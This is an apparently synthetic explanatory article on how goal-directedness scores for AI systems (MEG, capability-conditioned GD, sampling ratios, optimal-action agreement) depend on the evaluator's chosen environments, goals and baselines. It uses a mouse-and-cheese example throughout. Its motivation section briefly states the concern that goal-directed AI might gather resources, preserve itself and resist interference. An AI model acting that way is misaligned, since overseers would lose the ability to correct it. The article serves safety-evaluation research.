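# How goal-directedness scores depend on the choice of environments, candidate goals and baselines

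## What a goal-directedness score measures

A goal-directedness score measures how closely a system's actions resemble the pursuit of a goal. Researchers compute these scores mostly for AI systems, from small programs that move around a grid to large language models that carry out long tasks with tools, but the same calculation would work for an animal or a thermostat. Evaluators base the score on what the system does in a set of situations, without examining its internal workings.

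Researchers define goal-directedness in different ways. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal". *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines a system as goal-directed towards an outcome to the extent that we can predict its actions well by assuming it is optimising for that outcome. Effort and predictability usually occur together, but not always, and some of the disagreement between scores comes from this difference.

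### A mouse and some cheese

MacDermott and colleagues use the example of a mouse in the middle of a corridor. A piece of cheese is equally likely to be at the left or right end, and the mouse can smell which. It moves once, left or right, and either gets the cheese or doesn't.

The environment is the corridor and its rules, which determine where the cheese may lie, what the mouse can sense and what follows from each move. A policy is the rule, possibly random, by which the mouse picks an action given what it observes, such as "go towards the cheese four times in five" or "always go left". A utility function gives each outcome a number, and researchers use it as the formal stand-in for a goal. For the goal of getting cheese, it could give plus one for getting the cheese and minus one for missing it. The return is the total reward that a policy collects in one run of the task. A run here has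 a single move, so if the reward is also plus or minus one, the four-in-five mouse averages 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6, while a mouse that moves at random averages 0.

Return and utility are easy to confuse because they often have the same numerical values, as they do here. The reward is part of the task that the evaluator set, whereas a utility function is a guess about what the system is after, and several guesses may be under consideration at once. The always-left mouse averages a return of 0, no better than a coin flip, but every move it makes fits the guess that it wants to be at the left end.

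### Why evaluators want the number

The main reason to measure goal-directedness is the worry that AI systems will pursue goals nobody intended. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, argue that a very capable system with an unintended goal could do catastrophic harm, but only if it behaves coherently towards some goal. A sufficiently goal-directed system would also tend to gather resources, preserve itself and resist interference, because these help with almost any objective. If that is right, goal-directedness is worth tracking even before anyone knows what the system's goal is.

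The European Union's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI lists loss of control among four systemic risks that require assessment. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) rated 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control. It judged two of these properties, agency and goal misgeneralization (carrying an unintended goal from training into new situations), "weakly plausible", a label that describes the quality and direction of the evidence rather than a probability. The studies covered systems from mid-2025 or earlier, and none gave strong grounds for expecting its findings to hold in real deployment.

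A high score isn't bad in itself. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may want to raise it so that agents can work with less supervision, or may just want to monitor it. They add that under many ethical principles, goal-directedness is good only up to a point. For example, it is good to make money, but not by fraud.

### Dennett's idea

Most formal work on what justifies saying that a machine has a goal goes back to the philosopher Daniel Dennett. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) describes a mouse that can see a cat at one hole and cheese at another. We can predict that it will go towards the cheese without knowing any mouse anatomy, by crediting it with some beliefs and desires and working out what would be sensible given those. Dennett calls this the intentional stance. The alternatives are the physical stance, which predicts from physical makeup and the laws of nature,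 and the design stance, which predicts from how a thing is built to function. Someone playing against a chess computer could in principle use either alternative, but does far better by asking what the computer's best move would be.

On this view, ascribing a goal is justified when it helps to predict behaviour. This criterion seems too permissive, and Dennett (1981) himself raises a counterexample in *True Believers*. If we suppose that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, we correctly predict that it will stay put. Dennett replies that the ascription adds nothing, because we already knew what the lectern would do and chose the beliefs and desires to fit.

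*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) illustrates this with cases taken from Dennett. Newtonian physics predicts a falling stone's path more easily than the idea that the stone "wants" to reach the ground, which doesn't explain the parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "start heating if the room is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. For the move-choosing network inside AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, the goal description is simpler, because "it wants to win at Go" is short, while a mechanical description would be a vast list of apparently arbitrary weights.

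A score built on this idea therefore needs a baseline, an alternative explanation to compare with the goal. Orseau and colleagues use a collection of plain input-output rules, MacDermott and colleagues use uniform guessing, and Xu and Rivera compare a more goal-based way of generating policies with a less goal-based one. The choice of baseline matters a good deal. The lectern would score high against a baseline that predicts random movement, but not against one that predicts that furniture stays where it is.

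### Capability, and which goal

Goal-directedness is different from capability, though the two are easy to confuse. In March and April 2025, Everitt and colleagues asked eight language models, most of them from 2024, to estimate the height of a block from noisy measurements. Most did reasonably well when this was the whole task. When measuring was one step in building a tower, they did much worse, often because they took too few measurements, so they were not fully using a skill they had. Conversely, a model that measures badly will build a mediocre tower but can still be fully goal-directed if it does the best it can.

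Failure alone doesn't show whether a model lacks the goal or the ability to reach it. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model navigate grid mazes to a goal square. Its share of optimal moves fell as the grids got larger and the walls denser. The instruction stayed the same throughout, so the model probably did worse because the mazes were harder, not because it was less directed towards the goal.

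Some scores don't distinguish a lack of ability from a lack of effort. MacDermott and colleagues' measure drops as a system's choices become more random, whatever the cause, so a clumsy mouse and a half-hearted one can get the same score. Everitt and colleagues criticize earlier measures for this. But a clumsy mouse is also harder to predict than a skilled one, so the measure may still suit someone who mainly wants to know what the system will do next.

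How goal-directed a system is can also be confused with which goal it has. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the goal from behaviour, while MacDermott and colleagues ask to what extent the system pursues a goal at all. These questions differ because some goal fits any behaviour. For example, a utility function that gives every outcome zero makes every action optimal. Finding a goal that fits therefore tells us very little until we ask how much it helps to predict the behaviour. A high score also doesn't mean that the goal is desirable. On MacDermott and colleagues' measure, a mouse that always flees the cheese scores as high as one that always takes it.

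### The four inputs

Everything so far fits into one expression:

score = S(π, E, U, B)

Here π is the policy, the only input that belongs to the system. E is the environment set, which consists of the tasks or worlds in which the evaluator observes the system and the weight given to each. U is the goal class, the set of utility functions that the evaluator allows as candidate goals, and it may contain only one. B stands for the reference policies. One of them, the baseline policy, sets the score's zero point. Some scores also need an upper reference, the performance that counts as full goal-directedness. A specification is one complete choice of environment set, goal class, baseline policy and upper reference.

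The mouse example shows how much the last three inputs can change a score. It uses the simplest kind of score, which places the mouse's average on a scale from the baseline (0) to the upper reference (1), and changes one choice at a time. The mouse goes towards the cheese four times in five in the quiet corridor.

| What the evaluator changes | Mouse's average | Baseline | Upper reference | Score |
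|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing: quiet corridor, goal "get the cheese", random baseline, perfect play at the top | 0.6 | 0 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Environment set: half the trials run beside a fan, where the mouse finds the cheese only half the time | 0.3 | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Goal class: only "end up on the left" | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.00 |
| Baseline policy: a mouse that finds the cheese seven times in ten | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.33 |
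| Upper reference: the best that this mouse's nose allows, eight times in ten | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 1.00 |

The mouse is the same in every row, but its score ranges from zero to the maximum. None of the rows contains an error, and each choice is defensible for some purpose.

### Validity, reliability and comparability

Three terms from measurement theory help explain the results in such a table. The broadest is construct validity, which is whether a score measures the property it is supposed to measure. Citing the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl, *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) notes that this question arises whenever a test stands in for an attribute that nobody can measure directly. Goal-directedness is such an attribute, so the question applies to its scores.

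*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. About 78 per cent of the articles presenting them defined what the benchmark was meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Just over half of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity.

*Measurement Without Validity* (2026) describes several kinds of such evidence for tests of AI agents. Content validity is whether the tasks cover the whole property or only the part that is easy to score. Convergent evidence is agreement with other measures of the same thing, and discriminant evidence is a lack of agreement with measures of something else. Everitt and colleagues looked for both. They compared their score with how often a model rebuilt a tower that kept falling down and with how many measurements it took before giving an answer, and they checked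 that the score differed from plain task performance. They concede that the count of measurements cannot distinguish persistence from a language model getting stuck repeating the same output. Uuk and colleagues add external validity, which is whether a finding carries over from the test to real use.

Reliability is the narrower requirement that repeating the measurement gives nearly the same number. With ten trials, the four-in-five mouse's average return is typically about 0.25 away from its true value of 0.6, and with a thousand trials about 0.025 away. Only 16 per cent of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so in most of them a reader can't tell a real difference from such noise.

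A score can be reliable without being valid. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, points out that a benchmark can reproduce the same score while covering too little of its target. Suppose the evaluator always puts the cheese on the left. A mouse that always goes left then gets a perfect score for cheese-seeking on every repetition, even though it would go left wherever the cheese was.

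The scores of two or more systems are comparable when a difference between them reflects a difference in goal-directedness rather than in how it was measured. A score of 0.60 from the quiet corridor and a score of 0.30 from a test with half its runs beside the fan may come from two equally goal-directed mice, or from the same mouse on two occasions.

### When dependence on a choice is harmless

A goal-directedness score can depend on the evaluator's choices without being defective. A passenger who walks forward at 5 kilometres an hour inside a train moving at 100 is moving at 5 relative to the carriage and 105 relative to the ground, and both figures are correct. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that agency is relative in a similar way. To say whether a thermostat is an agent, an evaluator must first decide where the thermostat ends and the room begins,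 what counts as the source of its actions, which goals count as meaningful, and what counts as adapting. The choice of goals matters because even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees fits the goal "set the temperature to 20 degrees".

*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) contains the natural objection that agency then becomes a property of the observer's perspective rather than an objective feature of the system. Dennett's answer from 1981 seems good enough here. Anyone can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but how well it predicts once adopted is an objective fact. Similarly, once the evaluator has declared a specification, the score is a fact about how the system behaves under it, and anyone with access to the system can check it.

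Goal-directedness scores differ from speeds in one important way, which is that no general rule converts a score from one specification to another. Given the speed of the train, anyone can turn the passenger's 5 into 105 without measuring again, but finding the mouse's score of 0.30 beside the fan required running the trials there, even with its 0.60 in the quiet corridor already known. A declared choice is therefore harmless as long as the conclusion is limited to it, as in "this mouse scores 0.60 in a quiet corridor, against random movement and perfect play". The choice becomes a problem when the conclusion omits the specification and would have been different under another reasonable one.

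A second mouse has a perfect nose and could find the cheese every time, but it finds it nine times in ten, for an average return of 0.8. Measured against perfect play, the second mouse scores 0.80 and the first 0.60. If each mouse is instead measured against the best return its nose allows, the second still scores 0.80 but the first scores 1.00, so the ranking reverses. An evaluator should use the first comparison to predict which mouse is more likely to get the cheese, and the second to judge which mouse makes fuller use of the abilities it has. The claim that the second mouse is more goal-directed is true only under the first comparison, so a report that makes this claim should specify the comparison used.

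## How four scores are computed

Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) measures how much better a goal predicts a system's actions than uniform guessing does. Capability-conditioned goal-directedness (GD) places a system's return on a scale from random behaviour to full use of its abilities. The sampling ratio is how much more likely a policy is to come from a procedure that starts with goals than from one that doesn't. Optimal-action agreement is the share of a system's actions that an optimal policy could also have taken. The environment set, the goal class and the reference policies enter each calculation at different points, which the mouse in the corridor illustrates simply.

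### MEG: building predictions from a goal

MEG is a calculation based on Dennett's idea that we may ascribe a goal whenever it helps to predict behaviour. The first step is to work out what behaviour to expect from a system with that goal. The prediction has to allow for mistakes, because the mouse goes towards the cheese only four times in five, yet knowing where the cheese is clearly helps to predict where the mouse will go. MacDermott and colleagues therefore build a separate prediction for every level of competence that a cheese-seeking mouse could have, and use the one that fits best.

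They start from a causal model. For the corridor, its variables are where the cheese is, which way the mouse moves, and whether the mouse gets the cheese. The evaluator marks the move as the decision and adds the utility function for getting cheese, which is plus one if the mouse gets it and minus one if it doesn't.

A mouse's average utility can then lie anywhere between −1 and 1, and several policies usually reach the same average. For example, a mouse averages 0.6 if it succeeds four times in five whichever side the cheese is on, or if it always succeeds when the cheese is on the left but only three times in five when it is on the right. To choose between such policies, MacDermott and colleagues use the principle of maximum entropy, which goes back to a 1957 paper by Edwin Jaynes. The principle is to choose the most random probability distribution that meets a requirement, because it adds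 the fewest assumptions.

Entropy measures randomness as the average of minus the logarithm of each action's probability. Natural logarithms give entropy in nats, and a fair coin flip has 0.69 nats. The even-handed mouse has 0.50 nats and the lopsided one 0.34, so the even-handed policy, which has the higher entropy, is the prediction for an average of 0.6. The lopsided mouse does consistently better on the left, but wanting cheese doesn't explain why.

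In tasks with several decisions, the relevant quantity is causal entropy, which adds up the entropy of each decision given what the system knows at that point. The entropy of whole runs would be the wrong choice because it includes the randomness of the environment, so maximising it would favour actions with uncertain and possibly risky outcomes (Gleave and Toyer, 2022, *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*).

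Write M(u) for the set of highest-entropy policies for a utility function u, one for each average utility that some policy can reach. The score of a policy π is then

MEG(π, u) = the maximum, over policies m in M(u), of the average under π of Σ [ln m(a | s) − ln(1/n)]

Here s is what the system observes at a decision, a is the action it takes, and n is the number of available actions. The sum covers all decisions in a run. The first logarithm measures how well the goal-based policy m predicts the action, and the second measures how well uniform guessing predicts it.

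### The four-in-five mouse

With a single decision, every policy in M(u) chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(β × utility), where β is the rationality parameter. At β = 0 the model mouse moves at random, and as β grows it goes towards the cheese more reliably. Finding the score involves comparing the model mouse's behaviour at different values of β with the real mouse's behaviour.

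| β | Model mouse goes towards the cheese | Average log-probability of the actual moves | Gain over guessing (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | −0.69 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 65% | −0.56 | 0.14 |
| 0.69 (ln 2) | 80% | −0.50 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 88% | −0.53 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 98% | −0.82 | −0.13 |

The best model moves towards the cheese as often as the mouse does, and the score is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19 nats. A more confident model does worse because it gives the mouse's mistakes a probability near zero, so each mistake lowers the score a lot. For a mouse that always gets the cheese, the best β is infinite, so the model predicts every move with certainty and the score is 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69 nats.

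A score in nats measures an amount of evidence. Suppose the mouse succeeds in eight runs out of ten. That exact sequence of moves is about 6.9 times as likely under the 80% model as under coin flipping. The natural logarithm of 6.9 is 1.93, so the ten runs give 1.93 nats of evidence, an average of 0.193 per run.

The score rises much faster as the success rate approaches 100%. A mouse that succeeds 60% of the time scores only 0.02, and one that succeeds 90% of the time scores 0.37. Nearly half of the possible score comes from the last ten percentage points, because a model can predict with near certainty only when mistakes are very rare.

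### Soft value iteration and the gradient step

When actions have later consequences, the evaluator has to work backwards from the end of the task. MacDermott and colleagues do this with soft value iteration, an algorithm that Brian Ziebart developed for inverse reinforcement learning. Suppose a mouse first chooses one of two rooms and then one of two bowls in that room. Both bowls in the left room hold cheese, but only one in the right room does. A bowl with cheese is worth 1 and an empty bowl is worth 0.

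A perfect mouse has no reason to prefer either room, since it can get cheese in both. A mouse that makes mistakes does better on the left, where it can't go wrong. Soft value iteration captures this by valuing a room at (1/β) times the logarithm of the sum of exp(β × value) over its bowls. With β = 1, the left room is worth ln(e¹ + e¹) = 1.69 and the right room ln(e¹ + e⁰) = 1.31, so the model mouse goes left 59% of the time. In general, the soft value of taking action a in situation s is

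Q(s, a) = average of [utility now + (1/β) ln Σ exp(β Q(s′, a′))]

where s′ is the next situation and the sum runs over the actions a′ available there. At the last decision, only the utility that follows from it remains. The model policy takes each action with probability proportional to exp(β Q(s, a)). As β grows, the logarithm of the sum approaches β times the value of the best action, and the model becomes an optimal player.

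It remains to find the best β. MacDermott and colleagues show that the slope of predictive accuracy with respect to β has a simple form:

slope = average utility of the observed policy − average utility of the model policy

So the algorithm raises β when the system does better than the model and lowers β when the system does worse. For the four-in-five mouse, the algorithm starts at β = 0 with a step size of 1. The mouse averages 0.6 and the model 0, so β moves to 0.6. The model now averages 0.54, so β moves to 0.66, then to 0.68, and on towards 0.69. The accuracy curve has a single peak, so the algorithm can't get stuck on a lower one. When the best β is infinite, the algorithm never reaches it, but the score still converges.

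The slope of accuracy depends on the observed policy only through that policy's average utility. Since accuracy always starts level with guessing at β = 0, its peak also depends on the policy only through average utility. For a fixed task and utility function, two systems with the same average utility therefore always get the same MEG, however differently they behave. The lopsided mouse, for example, scores 0.19, the same as the even-handed one. Above the random level, higher average utility always means a higher score.

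An evaluator must be able to try other policies in the environment to run the algorithm, so a log of past behaviour isn't enough by itself. The evaluator can still use the log to estimate the observed behaviour, by averaging over the recorded runs. MacDermott and colleagues call the resulting estimate unbiased, which is true for any fixed model policy, but choosing β to fit the same runs pushes the score up slightly. For example, a mouse that flips coins should score 0, but with ten runs it would score about 0.05 nats on average, because the runs split exactly five and five only about a quarter of the time and every other split gives a positive score.

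### When the goal is unknown

The version of MEG described so far is known-utility MEG, which tests one stated utility function. Often the evaluator has only a vague suspicion about what a system is pursuing. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a content recommender that may be trying to influence its users' preferences, in a direction nobody can specify. For such cases they define unknown-utility MEG as the highest MEG over a class of goals.

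One way to specify the class is to name target variables and allow every utility function of those variables. If the target is whether the mouse gets the cheese, there are only three kinds of utility function: those that assign higher utility to getting it, those that assign higher utility to missing it, and those that assign the same utility to both. For large classes, MacDermott and colleagues represent the utility function with a neural network and adjust its weights and β together, again by following the slope. This search can stop at a local peak, so its result is in general a lower bound on the true score. They tried both versions in CliffWorld, a small grid world with a cliff along one edge.

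They also prove that if the mouse's move affects its weight only through an intermediate goal, getting the cheese, then its unknown-utility MEG for the cheese is at least as high as its MEG for its weight. The proof takes any utility function of weight and assigns each cheese outcome the average utility of the weights that follow from it. Every policy then has the same average utility under both functions, so both give the same predictions, and the class for cheese contains every prediction in the class for weight. In practice, an evaluator needn't look far into the future. If a system steers towards an outcome next week, and can affect it only through the state of things tomorrow, it will look at least as goal-directed towards tomorrow's state.

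### What MEG guarantees

MEG is never negative because M(u) includes uniform guessing, so the best prediction is at least as good as guessing. It can't exceed the sum of ln n over all decisions, because no model can do better than predict every action with certainty. A uniformly random policy scores 0, and a policy that is the only optimal one scores the maximum.

In the example with the two rooms, three of the four routes end in cheese. A mouse that always takes the same one of these three gets the cheese every time, but the best model based only on cheese spreads its prediction evenly over all three. The score is therefore ln 4 − ln 3 = 0.29 nats out of a possible 1.39. This seems right if the score is to measure evidence, since a creature with no interest in cheese could easily have a fixed habit that leads to it.

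MEG also stays the same if the evaluator multiplies the utility function by any nonzero number or adds a constant to it. Utilities have no natural unit, so a score that depended on the choice of unit would be arbitrary. MEG doesn't change because rescaling keeps policies in the same groups of equal average utility, so the most random policy in each group is the same. For example, if the evaluator doubles every utility, the best β halves and the predictions stay the same.

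Ordinary maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning, from which MacDermott and colleagues adapted their method, lacks this property. It describes behaviour by a list of features, such as how often the mouse reaches the cheese. As Gleave and Toyer explain, it finds the most random policy that matches the observed average of every feature. This gives each feature a weight, and the weights define the inferred reward function. The method also fits the overall size of the weights, which plays the role that β plays in MEG.

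If someone supplies their own utility function and leaves β at 1, the score depends on the scale of the utilities. For a mouse that always gets the cheese, MacDermott and colleagues report an accuracy of −0.13 with the original utilities and −0.018 after doubling them, so the mouse would seem more goal-directed towards twice the cheese utility than towards the utility itself. Doubling lowers the accuracy for the four-in-five mouse, because it is equivalent to moving from β = 1 to β = 2 in the table above, where the model's predictions are worse than guessing. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning of this kind also returns only utility functions that are weighted sums of the chosen features, whereas MEG accepts any utility function.

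A system always scores 0 for a utility function that its actions can't affect. If the mouse wants rain, every policy gives the same average utility, so M(u) contains only the most random policy, which is uniform guessing. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, object that this guarantee is weaker than it sounds. In a corridor without cheese, every behaviour scores 0, so 0 is also the highest possible score. They argue that this shows only that all behaviours are equally goal-directed, not that the mouse isn't goal-directed.

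Rajcic and Søgaard are right that a score of 0 is ambiguous. It is evidence against cheese-seeking only if the corridor contains cheese. Evaluators should therefore report each score alongside the highest score the environment allows for that goal. Rajcic and Søgaard also replace the cheese with a black hole, so that the outcome is the same whichever way the mouse moves. They suggest that the verdict then depends on how the evaluator formalises the situation, but the score is still 0 as long as both moves have the same utility.

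MEG also treats maximising and minimising alike. For a mouse that goes away from the cheese four times in five, the best β is −ln 2 and the score is again 0.19. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that MEG measures how unlikely the mouse's record with cheese is to be an accident, and that consistent failure is as unlikely to be an accident as consistent success. For anyone who disagrees, they suggest making the score negative whenever the policy's average utility is below that of random play.

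The evaluator's choice of environments determines which situations enter the average, how actions lead to outcomes in soft value iteration, and how many decisions can contribute evidence. The goal class is either a single utility function or a set of them over which MEG takes the maximum. The baseline is uniform guessing. MEG needs no upper reference, but the number of decisions and actions limits how high the score can be.

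### GD: return compared with ability

Everitt and colleagues compare returns instead of predictions. Their formula is

GD = (R(π) − R(π₀)) / (R(π*) − R(π₀))

where R is a policy's average return, π is the system's policy, π₀ chooses actions uniformly at random, and π* is the best policy open to a system with the same relevant capabilities. If the four-in-five mouse's nose is right only four times in five, its GD is 0.6/0.6 = 1.

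A GD of 1 means that the system fully uses its capabilities, and a GD of 0 means that it does no better than random play. Negative values mean that it does worse, which Everitt and colleagues call "anti-goal-directedness". A mouse that has the same nose but avoids the cheese four times in five has a GD of −1 and the same MEG as the cheese-seeker.

A value above 1 indicates that the evaluator has underestimated the system, since nothing can do better than its own best. If a separate smell test had suggested that the mouse's nose was 70% accurate, the upper reference would be 0.4 and the mouse would have a GD of 1.5. Underestimates that leave the score below 1 are harder to notice. With a perfect nose, the mouse's GD is 0.6, but if the evaluator wrongly put the nose's accuracy at 95%, the score would be a plausible 0.67.

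The evaluator supplies both reference points. Random play is easy to simulate, but nobody can observe π* directly. In their block-building experiment, Everitt and colleagues therefore tested each ability in a separate subtask and simulated how well a model would do if it used all of them fully. The environment set consists of the tasks over which the evaluator averages returns. The goal class contains only the goal in the instructions, so a language model that has learned to keep its answers short may get a low GD because it is also pursuing brevity.

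GD, like MEG, doesn't change when the evaluator adds a constant to every reward or multiplies all rewards by a positive number, because these changes cancel out in the fraction. In a single task, if π* is perfect play for every system and the utility function equals the reward, GD and known-utility MEG both rise with average return among systems that beat random play, so they rank those systems in the same order. The gaps between systems still differ; for example, a mouse that succeeds 60% of the time gets 20% of the maximum GD but only 3% of the maximum MEG. If π* instead varies with each system's capabilities, the rankings can differ too.

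Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that conditioning on capability could help with cases such as a stone that "wants" cheese but can't move. The best available policy and random play earn the same there, so the formula divides zero by zero and gives no score. That seems better than MEG's 0, which readers might mistake for a finding.

### The sampling ratio: policies that come from goals

Xu and Rivera start from a different question: if someone generated policies by first choosing a goal, how often would this policy come up? They set out the mathematics for deterministic worlds and policies, in which a policy is a list with one action for each state. They generate policies in three ways, from the least to the most goal-based:

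1. Uniform policy sampling picks a policy at random from all possible ones.
2. Uniform reward sampling gives every state or transition (a move from one state to another) a random reward between −1 and 1, and then picks a policy that is optimal or nearly so for those rewards.
3. Uniform sparsity sampling gives random rewards to only some of the states or transitions and roughly zero to the rest, and then picks a near-optimal policy in the same way.

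Sparse rewards are meant to favour simple goals. If every transition can have its own reward, some convoluted reward function can explain almost any behaviour, so rewards are limited to a few places, which makes the function simpler to describe. Sparse rewards should also produce far-sighted policies, since the system may have to take many unrewarded steps to reach a reward. Near-optimal policies count because no real system is exactly optimal for anything interesting.

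The score G is the policy's probability under a more goal-based method divided by its probability under a less goal-based one, for example

G(π) = P(π | random rewards) / P(π | random policy)

For example, suppose a mouse lives in a cage with two nests, and at each step it either stays in its nest or crosses to the other one. It has four possible policies: settle in the left nest, settle in the right nest, always stay put, and always cross. Uniform policy sampling picks each with probability 1/4. Each nest has a randomly drawn reward, which the mouse receives for every step it spends there. The optimal policy is to settle in the better nest, so each settling policy is optimal half the time and the other two never are. The ratio is therefore (1/2)/(1/4) = 2 for each settling policy and 0 for the other two. If near-optimal policies also counted, these zeros could become small positive numbers.

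Rewarding only one of the two nests gives the same probabilities, so sparse rewards make no difference in this cage. They would matter only in a larger world where the system has to travel to reach them. In the one-move corridor, if every combination of smell and move gets its own random reward, "always towards the cheese" and "always left" are optimal equally often, and every policy has a ratio of 1. The ratio can separate goal-based policies from random ones only if consequences stretch over several steps or rewards depend on a shared outcome, such as getting the cheese.

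In a world of any size, nobody can go through all possible reward functions to find P(π | random rewards). A world with 10 states and 4 actions already has more than a million policies, and a tiny change in the rewards can change which of them is optimal. Xu and Rivera avoid the problem by training a classifier. Toss a fair coin, and generate a policy from random rewards if it lands heads and at random if it lands tails. The classifier learns to estimate the probability p that a given policy came from heads. By Bayes' rule,

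p = ½ P(π | random rewards) / [½ P(π | random rewards) + ½ P(π | random policy)]

The halves cancel, and rearranging gives

G(π) = p / (1 − p)

So the score is the classifier's odds. For the mouse that settles on the left, p is (1/2)/(1/2 + 1/4) = 2/3, and the odds are 2 to 1, as before. The coin has to be fair because if the training set contained three goal-based policies for every random one, all the odds would be three times too high, and the evaluator would have to divide them by three.

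The ratio runs from 0 to infinity and is neutral at 1, whereas MEG and GD are 0 at the baseline level. The estimate is only as good as the classifier. Xu and Rivera trained classifiers on small random worlds and on the internal activations of language models. In the second case, the score no longer depends on behaviour alone.

Earlier work by Orseau and colleagues calculates a similar quantity, the probability that a system is an agent rather than a mere device, given a record of its behaviour. Their agents take an optimal action with probability 1 − ε and otherwise pick a different action at random, and the calculation averages over every error rate ε and over many goals. Suppose the only goal is cheese, and a mouse goes towards it in eight runs out of ten. Averaging over all error rates gives this sequence a probability of 1/495, compared with 1/1,024 for coin flipping. The odds are only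 about 2 to 1, whereas the best-fitting model gave 6.9 to 1. They are lower because averaging includes a penalty for not knowing the error rate in advance, which MEG does not apply.

In the sampling ratio, the goal class is a probability distribution over reward functions, the baseline is the less goal-based sampling method, and the environment set is the world or worlds in which the policies operate. The ratio has no upper reference. It averages over the goal class, so a policy scores high only if it suits many of the goals that the sampling produces. Unknown-utility MEG instead takes the maximum over its goal class, so one well-fitting goal is enough for a high score.

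### Agreement with an optimal policy

The simplest score counts correct moves. For their maze experiment, Arghal and colleagues found the optimal moves with A* search, a standard method for finding shortest paths. For each run they calculated

agreement = (number of steps on which the system took an optimal action) / (number of steps)

and then averaged over runs. If several moves are equally good, any of them counts. The four-in-five mouse has an agreement of 0.80.

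The agreement score has no baseline. Random play earns 0.50 in the corridor, 0.25 in a maze where one of four moves is right, and 0.50 where two of the four are right. An agreement of 0.60 is therefore only slightly better than random play in some environments and much better in others. Rescaling the mouse's 0.80 so that random play scores 0 and perfect play scores 1 gives 0.60, the same as its GD against perfect play. In longer tasks this adjustment wouldn't make the two scores match, because agreement gives every step equal weight, whether a mistake adds one step or makes the whole task fail.

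Arghal and colleagues also measured how far the system's policy is from the optimal one, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. This is the mean of how far each of two probability distributions is from their average. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and reaches its maximum, 0.69 nats, if they have no action in common. The four-in-five mouse moves "towards" and "away" with probabilities (0.8, 0.2) and the optimal policy with probabilities (1, 0), so their average is (0.9, 0.1). The mouse is 0.04 nats from this average and the optimal policy is 0.11 nats from it, so the divergence is 0.07. A mouse that moves at random has a divergence of 0.22.

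To calculate it, Arghal and colleagues estimated the probabilities of the system's choices by counting its actions in each state. Probabilities read from the language model's output would have given little information about how often it would settle on a different move, because by the time such a model has finished reasoning, it has settled on one move and gives it a probability close to 1.

Counting can overstate the divergence in states that come up rarely. If an evaluator sees the four-in-five mouse move only once in a state, the estimated policy there is either perfect, with a divergence of 0, or entirely wrong, with a divergence of 0.69. The average is 0.14, almost twice the true value. Averaging across states adds to the error because it gives every visited state equal weight, even one that came up in a single run. Agreement instead counts a state every time the system passes through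 it.

The two measures also treat ties differently. Arghal and colleagues define the optimal policy as choosing evenly among equally good moves. On an open grid, if the goal is up and to the right, moving up first is as good as moving right first. A system that always moves up first has a perfect agreement of 1, but its divergence on such squares is 0.22, the same as for the mouse that moves at random in the corridor. Divergence is therefore higher even though the system reaches the goal equally well, so agreement seems the better measure of goal-directedness wherever ties are common.

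For both measures, the environment set consists of the mazes and the states the system passes through in them. The goal class contains only the stated goal. The upper reference is perfect play in the actual maze, with no adjustment for the system's ability.

### The four scores and their choices

| Score | Environment set | Goal class | Baseline | Upper reference | Scale | Four-in-five mouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
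| MEG | Situations the system meets, and what its actions lead to | One utility function, or the best-fitting one in a class | Uniform guessing | None, but a ceiling of ln n per decision | 0 up to the ceiling, in nats | 0.19 |
| GD | Tasks over which the evaluator averages returns | The goal in the instructions | Uniformly random actions | Best return within the system's capabilities | 0 is random play, 1 is full use of capabilities, and negative values are possible | 1.00 if its nose is right four times in five, 0.60 if its nose is perfect |
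| Sampling ratio | The world or worlds in which the policies operate | A probability distribution over reward functions | A less goal-based way of generating policies | None | 0 to infinity, with 1 neutral | None, since the basic definition covers only deterministic policies |
| Optimal-action agreement | States along each run, counted at every visit | The stated goal | None, and the chance level varies | Optimal policy, with any tied action correct | 0 to 1 | 0.80 |
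| Divergence from the optimal policy (companion to agreement) | Visited states, each counted once | The stated goal | None | Optimal policy, with an even choice among ties | 0 (identical) to 0.69 nats | 0.07 |

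## Choosing and weighting the test environments

The evaluator chooses the environments but doesn't fully control which situations enter the score, because in any task with more than one step, the system's own actions help determine which situations it encounters.

### How one move can change the whole score

A policy's MEG score depends on how well a goal predicts its behaviour in the states it actually visits, so two almost identical policies can get very different scores if an early choice takes them to different states. MacDermott and colleagues list this as a limitation of MEG.

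Suppose that a mouse starts in front of a green door and a red door. Behind each door is a row of ten chambers. In each chamber the mouse turns left or right, and only one of the turns earns a piece of cheese, so each row offers ten pieces. Two mice both always take the turn with the cheese in the green row and turn at random in the red row. They differ only at the doors, where one always chooses green and the other always chooses red, so they agree in 20 of the 21 places where a mouse has to choose.

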